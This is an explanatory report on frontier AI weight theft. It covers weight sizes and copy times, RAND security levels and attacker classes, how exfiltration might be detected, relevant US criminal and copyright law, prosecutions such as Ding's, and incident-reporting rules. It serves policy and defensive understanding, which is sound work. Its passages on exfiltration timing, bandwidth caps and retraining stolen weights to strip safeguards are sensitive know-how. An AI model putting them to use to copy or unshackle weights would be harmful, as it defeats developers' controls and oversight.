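# How the US Government Would Respond to the Theft of a Frontier AI Model's Weights

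## What model weights are and why a stolen copy is unlike a stolen object

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have a trillion of them. Anyone who copies the weights and can run the comparatively small amount of code that goes with them has the working model. The companies with the most capable American models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their weights secret and sell access to the models' answers. As far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen the weights of one of these models, and the US government has never had to respond to such a theft. Its options would depend heavily on what kind of thing had been stolen.

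### Weights and the models they belong to

A language model is a long calculation. The computer splits a piece of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Inference means running a trained model in this way to get answers from it.

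Training sets the weights automatically, using the same calculation with one more step. The computer predicts each next token in a very large amount of existing text, compares the prediction with the token that followed, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

Almost everything expensive about a model goes into producing its weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, focused on protecting the weights because they are the product of processing power, training data and improvements in method. They cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model, which is cheap by comparison. The RAND team put that cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

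A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, defines a closed model as one that people outside the company can use only through an interface the company controls, such as a chat window. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them. The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, while many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation, the kind of attack in that title, means training one model on another's answers, which copies abilities without copying weights.

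### How big the file is

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so the calculation has to start from an open-weight model. Mistral (2026), a French developer, reports that its Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights. Only 52 billion of them are active for any one token, but a thief needs them all because different tokens use different parts of the model.

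The size of the file then depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. Mistral offered its previous large model in formats of half a byte and one byte per parameter, with a two-byte version on request. At one byte each, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, which fits on a single portable drive. A connection of 1 gigabit a second would transfer the file in about 2.3 hours, and one of 10 gigabits a second in about 14 minutes. The two-byte version would take twice as long and the half-byte version half as long. The closed models may well be larger, but the estimates in circulation are in roughly the same range. RAND cited one that put GPT-4 in the terabytes.

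Size is still the defender's best physical advantage, because an engineer can carry a design idea out of the building in their head but not a terabyte of weights. A developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabit a second, the same file would take 97 days to copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme along these lines, meant to stretch a covert copy from minutes or hours to days or years. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth on its network, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 commentary, but not yet in the hardware itself, where a limit is harder to tamper with. Experts interviewed by the RAND team disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling. AI Frontiers'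 *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the copying as trivial for anyone with unthrottled access.

### What the thief gains and the owner keeps

A thief who steals model weights copies them, so the developer still has every file it had before, unlike a manufacturer whose prototype jet engine is stolen. The developer's service runs as usual and its customers notice nothing. Because nothing is missing, the developer has to look for traces of the copying to find out whether a theft has happened.

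Making further copies costs the thief almost nothing, and each one is identical to the original and takes no longer to make than the first. An investigator who seizes a drive with the weights on it cannot tell from the drive alone whether there are other copies. Any stolen computer file can be copied this way, but most stolen files of industrial value are plans, and the thief still has to build the product. In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote that losing weights to China would be less like losing a blueprint and more like losing a finished product (published by Senator Banks's office as *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

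The thief also no longer needs the developer. A customer of a closed model has to send every request through the company, which can log it, refuse it or close the account. The government can also cut off access through the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Senator Schiff's office, in its *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated the suspension to 12 June and also named a second Anthropic model, Mythos 5. An order to one company could cut off the models' users because they had never held the weights. The same order would not affect a copy on a thief's own machines, which needs only suitable chips to run.

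A stolen copy would not keep the developer's safeguards for long. People who try to get forbidden answers out of a hosted model work through its inputs, and whatever they achieve is temporary. A person with the weights can retrain them to make a fully unconstrained copy, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, likens stolen closed weights to open-weight models, except that the mitigations may be missing, since a thief has no reputation, licence or customers to lose.

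How long a stolen copy stays valuable is debatable. It gets no updates while the developer goes on to train better models, so it loses value to a rival who wants to lead the field. *AI Security Priorities* nonetheless puts the possible loss to a country at years of technological advantage. The comparison with newer models matters less to a thief who wants the model for a particular harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The copy can still do everything a year later that it could on the day of the theft, even if defences against it have improved.

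### Three imagined thefts

The possible responses differ so much with the circumstances that it helps to fix three cases and hold on to them.

In the insider case, an employee of an American developer copies the weights and is still in the United States with them. The theft involves one known company and one person, who is within reach of American police and courts.

In the state intrusion case, a foreign intelligence service breaks into the developer's network and copies the weights to servers in its own country. The service has good reason to keep the theft secret, and an American search warrant has no force in that country.

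In the public leak case, criminals copy the weights and post them for anyone to download. The posting reveals the theft, but soon there are too many copies to count. The RAND team noted that once developers deliberately make a model's weights public, securing particular copies no longer has any value, and the same is true after a leak.

### How well developers guard the weights

The usual framework for assessing such thefts comes from the same RAND work. Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop.

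| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

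On this scale, the insider and the criminals in the public leak case both belong to OC3, and the state intrusion case belongs to OC4 or OC5. These classes differ greatly in capability. In 2024 the RAND team listed 38 distinct ways of getting at weights, in nine groups that run from unpatched software through bribery to an armed break-in. They judged that states could feasibly use eight of the 38, but the three lower classes could not. They also wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Their interviewees disagreed about how much protection is enough, with views ranging from SL3 measures holding off every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

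Two years later, the developers appear to be near the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which is adequate against criminals and insiders but not against states. This is a commentator's judgement, not based on an inspection, but the companies' own documents support it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter standard that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, partly to protect weights. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the companies' safety plans, pointed out that the standard explicitly does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by recruiting an insider. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft of its models among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness.

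Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. One technical reason, Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025, is that nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet, and a commercial model has to be online to earn money. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier model companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

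Even the SL3 rating may overstate the companies' security. The same commentary lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 that took little skill to exploit. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. A few weeks earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed information about the same model.

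### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights.

None of the incidents on record is a known theft of a frontier model's weights. According to published accounts, a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 took information about the company's technology but not a model. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, which is not the same as having its weights. Early in 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. Banks and Grassley cite the case in their letter but do not describe what he took as weights.

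Weights have leaked, however. The RAND team counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cited Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Meta had already been sharing its model with approved researchers, so the leak did not require a break-in, which may be why the later report does not count it as a theft. Meta's leak is the closest precedent for the public leak case.

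The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model's weights. National security experts told the RAND team that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the team noted that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. If a foreign service had taken a frontier model in 2025, the public record would look much as it does now.

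## What counts as theft of model weights, and which laws it breaks

Theft of a model's weights means copying them, or knowingly taking a copy from someone else, without the developer's permission. The copy must be complete enough to run. Either an employee or an outside hacker can commit the theft. It is still theft if the thief later compresses or retrains the copy, because he still has a working model. Prosecutors would rely mainly on statutes that Congress wrote for trade secrets and computer break-ins, which fit some kinds of theft far better than others.

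### Four things that people also call stealing a model

In distillation, a company asks a closed model a very large number of questions through its ordinary interface and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The new model has its own weights and can differ from the original in size and design, but it imitates the original on the kinds of question the company asked. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model against their wishes, which was the subject of a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation.

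A person who uses a hosted model without permission, for instance with a stolen password, gets the model's answers but not its weights. The group that got into Mythos Preview had only this kind of access.

Someone who steals training methods and research secrets still needs chips, data, engineers and time to build a model. A rival that has all of these might prefer the methods to the weights, since the methods help with later models and the stolen weights become outdated.

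The last case close to theft starts with a lawful copy. A developer may give its weights under contract to another organisation, such as a cloud company that runs the model for customers. If that organisation passes them on, the recipient has the complete working model, as a thief would after a break-in. The developer would first claim breach of contract, but the transfer can also be a crime if the organisation knew it had no right to make it.

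### The three main offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two trade-secret offences, sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code. Section 1030 of the same title is the main computer-intrusion law. The table lists the elements of the trade-secret offences from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The maximum penalties for each count come from The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

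| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without authorisation, intending to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knowing or intending that this would injure the owner. The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. | 10 years and $250,000 |
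| Economic espionage (§ 1831) | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. | 15 years and $5 million |
| Computer intrusion (§ 1030) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or exceeded his authorisation, and obtained information. | 1 year for a first offence, or 5 if he did it for gain, to further another crime, or for information worth over $5,000 |

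An organisation faces larger fines for the trade-secret offences. The maximum is either a fixed sum ($5 million under § 1832 or $10 million under § 1831) or three times what the secret was worth to the organisation, including the research costs it avoided, whichever is greater. If the secret were valued at GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million, the maximum would be $234 million.

In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading software, partly because the bank used the software only internally and had no plan to sell it. Congress responded that year by amending § 1832 to cover trade secrets related to a "product or service." The developer of a closed model doesn't sell the weights either, but it sells a service that runs on them, so the amended wording covers them.

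Section 1030 is weak against insiders who are allowed to access the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access. He was allowed to use the database, and the statute does not prohibit using it for an improper purpose. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights would have the same defence, so prosecutors might be able to charge only the trade-secret offences unless the engineer had got into a system he was not allowed to use.

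A state intrusion would break all three statutes. The trade-secret offences cover conduct abroad if an act in furtherance of the crime takes place in the United States, and copying files from American servers would qualify. Prosecutors could charge foreign intelligence officers but would struggle to arrest them.

Section 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone economically, so a thief who leaks the weights publicly for nothing, perhaps out of political conviction, could deny having that intent. Prosecutors would answer that the benefit can go to anyone except the owner, and that people who download a frontier model for free plainly gain from it. Section 1030 has no such requirement, so a leaker who had broken in would be guilty under it whatever his motive.

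### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding's conviction is the closest to one for stealing model weights. He joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The indictment's seven categories of trade secret cover the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, the systems it built around another company's chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. None covers model weights. Ding took the technology for training and running large models, so his case counts as theft of methods.

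According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he moved more than 1,000 files out of Google's network between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text from the files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection by Google, which monitored and logged some transfers out of its network. The method would not have worked for weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too much to paste into a notes application, and an upload of that size is much easier to notice.

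In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, wrote to Ding about a job as its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for training large models. One of its documents described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

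Google caught him through a later, more careless upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he moved more files to a second personal account. Google noticed and questioned him on 8 December. He told the investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing the statement.

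Ding emailed his resignation on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. By then Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

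Police arrested him that March on four counts of trade-secret theft, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. In February 2025 a grand jury replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. At the trial in January 2026 his lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that breaking an employer's rules is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January, three years and eight months after the first upload, the jury deliberated for three hours and found him guilty on all 14 counts.

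On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned half of the verdict by acquitting Ding of the seven espionage counts. He did so because Ding had copied the files by the spring of 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese government, such as his application to a state-sponsored talent programme, came from the last months of that year. At an earlier hearing Chhabria had said that it was "very hard" to infer an intent in April from conduct in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. Chhabria also wrote in his order that nothing at trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

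Prosecutors can still use § 1831 against a thief of weights after the ruling, but timing matters a great deal. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had earlier refused to dismiss the espionage charges, holding that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. An employee whom a foreign service had recruited before he copied the weights would therefore be easier to prosecute than Ding was. If he copied them first and looked for a buyer later, prosecutors would face the same difficulty over the copying as they did in Ding's case. Delivering the weights to a foreign government would also be an offence, because § 1831 covers sending a secret as well as taking it. Ding's prosecutors did not prove that he made such a delivery.

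On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the conduct was. Ding must also repay more than $189,000. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gave it as $2,500.

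Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to an Israeli news report, Kikar HaShabbat's *ארה"ב זועמת*.

A sentence of under a year, when the maximum is ten years on each count, may seem a weak deterrent to someone who could sell a frontier model, but a thief of weights would probably face a higher range. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the range for theft depends heavily on financial loss, and a judge may estimate the loss of a trade secret from its development cost or from the drop in its value. The development cost of frontier weights would put the loss at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If the judge instead used the drop in value, a defendant whom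 the FBI caught before he had used or shared the copy could argue that the developer had lost almost nothing, since it still had the model and its customers.

### The recorder at OpenAI

A more recent case also involves an insider at a leading developer, though so far it concerns conversations rather than weights. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company used its own models to help trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. OpenAI dismissed him and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that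 he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data.

Officials initially described the case as a matter of national security. Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, and that Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse refused to release him. A month later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

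On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for his work, so having it does not prove theft. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

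Even if a jury convicts him on the present charge, the case will not test how the law applies to weights. Prosecutors started with an offence they could prove quickly. It is easier to establish whether someone secretly recorded a meeting than whether the contents were a trade secret and whom he meant to benefit.

### Whether weights qualify as a trade secret

To prove a trade-secret offence, prosecutors must first show that the weights are a trade secret. The Economic Espionage Act covers almost any business, scientific or technical information in any form, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.

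The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. The developer does not publish them, and sharing them in confidence with a cloud company does not end their secrecy. They have value because customers pay for access to a model that they cannot run themselves. Ding's jurors had to decide which of a large set of documents were trade secrets, whereas a jury in a weights case might have only one file to consider.

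A defence lawyer could still dispute the value of keeping the weights secret, which would be lower if an open-weight model performed nearly as well. The developer could reply that customers kept paying for the closed model when they could have used the open one for free. The lawyer might also argue that no one can read the weights and explain what the secret is. That argument seems weak, because the definition covers information however its owner stores it, and a thief can run the weights without understanding them.

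Secrecy is a bigger problem after a public leak, because a file that stays on the open internet long enough becomes generally known and stops being a trade secret. The person who took it would still be guilty under § 1832, since it was secret when he took it. People who download it later may have committed no trade-secret offence, even if they know where it came from, so the statute would be of little use against the spread.

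### Whether poor security could defeat a prosecution

Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so a defendant can argue that the developer guarded its weights too poorly for them to qualify. The defendant could cite the known gaps in the leading companies' security.

The argument would probably fail against a developer that took ordinary precautions, because the measures only have to be reasonable and don't have to stop every thief. In *United States v. Chung* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a Boeing engineer who had kept aerospace documents at home for China's benefit. Boeing had not locked up the documents, but it had guards, staff training and confidentiality rules, and the court considered that enough. That court's rulings bind federal trial judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The Ding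 indictment lists similar measures at Google, including badge checks, logs of file transfers, limits on who could see sensitive material, and confidentiality agreements. Those measures failed to stop Ding for a year, but his theft convictions still stand.

A developer could lose on this point if it was careless with the weights themselves. If it let thousands of employees copy them without a work reason, or left them on a server anyone could reach, a jury might well decide that it had not treated them as a secret. This matters most in the insider case, where § 1030 may be unavailable under *Van Buren*. In the other two cases an outsider breaks in, and liability under § 1030 does not depend on how well the owner protected the information.

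Prosecutors can also avoid the problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), another appeals court held that these charges do not require an actual trade secret, only that the defendant believed he was getting one. In any case, a developer would have to describe its security in court, which it may not want to do. The Economic Espionage Act lets a judge order that trade secrets be kept confidential during the trial.

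### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright matters mostly because it survives publication. Trade secret protection ends once everyone has the weights, but a copyright owner can still demand that a website remove a copy. Meta sent copyright takedown notices after its model leaked in 2023. Wilful infringement can be a federal crime, with up to five years in prison for serious cases. Whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled.

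The first argument against copyright in model weights is that they lack a human author. US copyright protects original works by human beings, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court confirmed that a work whose only author is a machine does not qualify. An automatic process sets every weight, and no engineer chooses or could predict any one of them. The expense of training does not make weights copyrightable, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not earn copyright. The developer would have a stronger copyright claim to the ordinary code that runs the model.

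The argument for copyright protection is that people shape the weights. Engineers select the training data, design the model, decide which answers to reward and retrain it until they are satisfied, much as a photographer makes creative choices and leaves the camera to record the image. Developers could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which the Copyright Act defines to include instructions that a computer uses indirectly. But copyright covers a particular expression, not the ideas or methods behind it. The engineers mostly choose methods, and the training calculation produces the particular numbers. A prosecutor who could bring a trade-secret charge would have little reason to rely on copyright, though a developer trying to have leaked copies taken down might have no other legal claim.

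### Why distillation fits the statutes badly

A company that distils a model takes none of the things that these statutes most clearly protect. The answers it collects are not secret, because the developer sends them to customers, and it does not copy the weights. Distillation also resembles reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, and the Economic Espionage Act excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. Developers' contracts commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime.

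Developers can reasonably counter with *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a civil case about a database of insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote on the owner's website, but a competitor had used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating a trade secret even though each quote was public. A court might reason the same way about millions of answers from a closed model. One weakness in the comparison is that collecting enough quotes reproduced Compulife's database, whereas no number of ordinary answers is a copy of the weights.

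Section 1030 does not fit a customer who signs up and pays, because the developer has given them access. It fits better once the developer has told a company to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a firm had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after a written demand to stop, and switched internet addresses to get round a block. A company that kept opening new accounts after a developer had banned it would be in a similar position. If it used false names, prosecutors could also consider wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, but they would have to persuade a court that the model's answers count as property.

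Copyright also offers little protection for a model's answers. Like the weights, they may not qualify because copyright requires a human author, and OpenAI's terms have given customers whatever rights the company holds in the answers they receive.

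## How a theft would be noticed and who would have to be told

Months can pass between the copying of the weights and the developer's first suspicion, between that suspicion and confirmation that a usable copy has left its systems, and between confirmation and the government finding out. No federal law in force at the end of November 2026 requires a developer to report a theft of weights simply because it happened.

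### How long each step can take

In Linwei Ding's theft from Google, nearly all the delay came before the company suspected anything. Google first noticed one of his uploads more than 18 months after he began. It then took about three weeks to find the earlier uploads, and the FBI searched his home about a week after that.

Confirming a theft can also be slow or impossible. A developer may find that an intruder reached the machines that hold the weights but be unable to tell whether the intruder took a complete copy, especially if the intruder erased the activity logs. Microsoft faced a similar problem after hackers based in China read American officials' email in 2023 using a stolen signing key, a small secret file that let them forge logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers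 had obtained the key.

If the weights are leaked publicly, the developer and the government may both learn of the theft from the posting. The developer can then confirm it quickly by comparing the posted file with its own, though the weights may have been copied long before.

### What a developer would look for

The clearest sign of a theft would be the amount of data leaving the network. A model's answers are text and take up little space, so a terabyte going to an unfamiliar address stands out. A careful thief would copy the weights slowly, which is harder to tell from ordinary traffic, but a copy that takes months also gives the developer more time to notice it.

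Unusual activity around the weights can also be a sign of theft. An account may read files that its owner doesn't need for work, or log in from an unusual place. Copies may pile up on a machine where they aren't needed, or someone may switch off the logging. None of this proves theft, because engineers load weights onto new machines and make backups as part of their jobs. A developer therefore has to sort through many legitimate copies to find an unauthorized one.

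People's behavior can also point to a theft, but an employer sees only some of it. Ding hid his own company from Google, and both he and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused over the recorder at OpenAI, had one-way tickets abroad. Police can find a flight booking far more easily than an employer can, which is one reason for a developer to call the FBI when it only suspects a theft.

The first sign may come from outside the company, such as a ransom demand or an offer to sell the model. Mandiant, Google's security firm, reported that 57 per cent of the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 first heard of them from an outsider. A developer might also recognise its model in someone else's service by a fingerprint, a feature of the weights or answers that identifies a copy. This works only if the thief lets other people use the copy, so it would not reveal a foreign intelligence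 service running the model on its own machines for its own analysts.

### How the government might know first

American intelligence agencies could discover a theft before the developer suspects one. They might intercept foreign officials' conversations about the model, learn of the theft from an informant, or find the weights on a foreign server. They would be more likely to detect the weights arriving abroad than leaving the developer's network, because American law sharply restricts agencies that collect foreign intelligence from monitoring networks inside the United States.

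In the Microsoft case, the government detected the breach before the company did. The State Department noticed unusual access to its own email in June 2023, about a month after it began, and told Microsoft. It could do this because it was a customer with access to its own logs. The government would have no such logs for an AI company's weights, and any warning it gave would probably come from secret sources.

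An agency that warned the developer would risk exposing its source, because if the developer suddenly shut the intruder out, the foreign intelligence service might work out that the Americans had one. A 2013 executive order, still the basic policy, tells agencies to pass threat reports quickly to the targeted company, but also to protect their sources. The intelligence agencies' formal duty to warn covers threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone, but not the theft of property, however dangerous that property is.

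### Whether federal law requires a report

The law most likely to create a duty to report is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once its final rule takes effect, companies in 16 sectors will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident after they reasonably believe one has occurred. They will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps companies defend their networks. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final one. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

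A frontier developer would probably fall under the rule. Artificial intelligence is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and the draft covered any company in a listed sector above the small-business threshold, as well as suppliers of information technology to the federal government. Theft alone would probably be enough to require a report, because the draft counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a company did not report, CISA could issue a subpoena (Infosecurity Magazine, *US*, 2026). All of this could change, since industry has pressed CISA to narrow the rule and nobody outside the government has seen the final text.

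Securities law already requires a company with publicly traded shares to disclose a cyber incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. Meta, SpaceXAI and Google's parent company had listed shares at the start of October 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Even for listed companies, the rule gives little early warning, because the four days start only when the company decides that the theft is material. The disclosure is also public, so the thief would learn that the developer knows. The Attorney General can postpone a disclosure that would endanger national security. A company that wants a postponement has to ask the FBI, so the government would learn of the theft from the request.

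Defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The contract clause that requires this protects sensitive government information and the systems that hold it. A developer that sells models to the military would have to report a break-in to those systems, but might not have to report the theft of weights from a separate commercial network. A wider rule for federal contractors, which the government proposed in 2023, would fit such a theft better. The draft gave suppliers of information technology eight hours to report an incident, including one on systems they use to develop the product. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reported that the government projected a final version for September 2026.

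The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company that hid a theft might embarrass itself, but would not break the law by violating the accord.

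A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would fill the gap directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department designate the most capable models and require their developers to report incidents within seven days of discovering them. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to weights and their theft, even if no one is injured, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce could pass the reports to the intelligence agencies and the police. The seven-day deadline is much longer than CIRCIA's 72 hours, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

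### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in nearly identical terms. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the systems where they belong), counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This condition appears in the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final New York text published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

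| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force | Is theft alone reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident | 1 January 2026 | No, only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that the incident occurred | 1 January 2027 | No, only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
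| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from having reason to believe that the incident occurred | 1 January 2027 | No, only if it leads to death or bodily injury |

The dates for California and Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Some Illinois duties start in 2028, but incident reporting starts when the law takes effect, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

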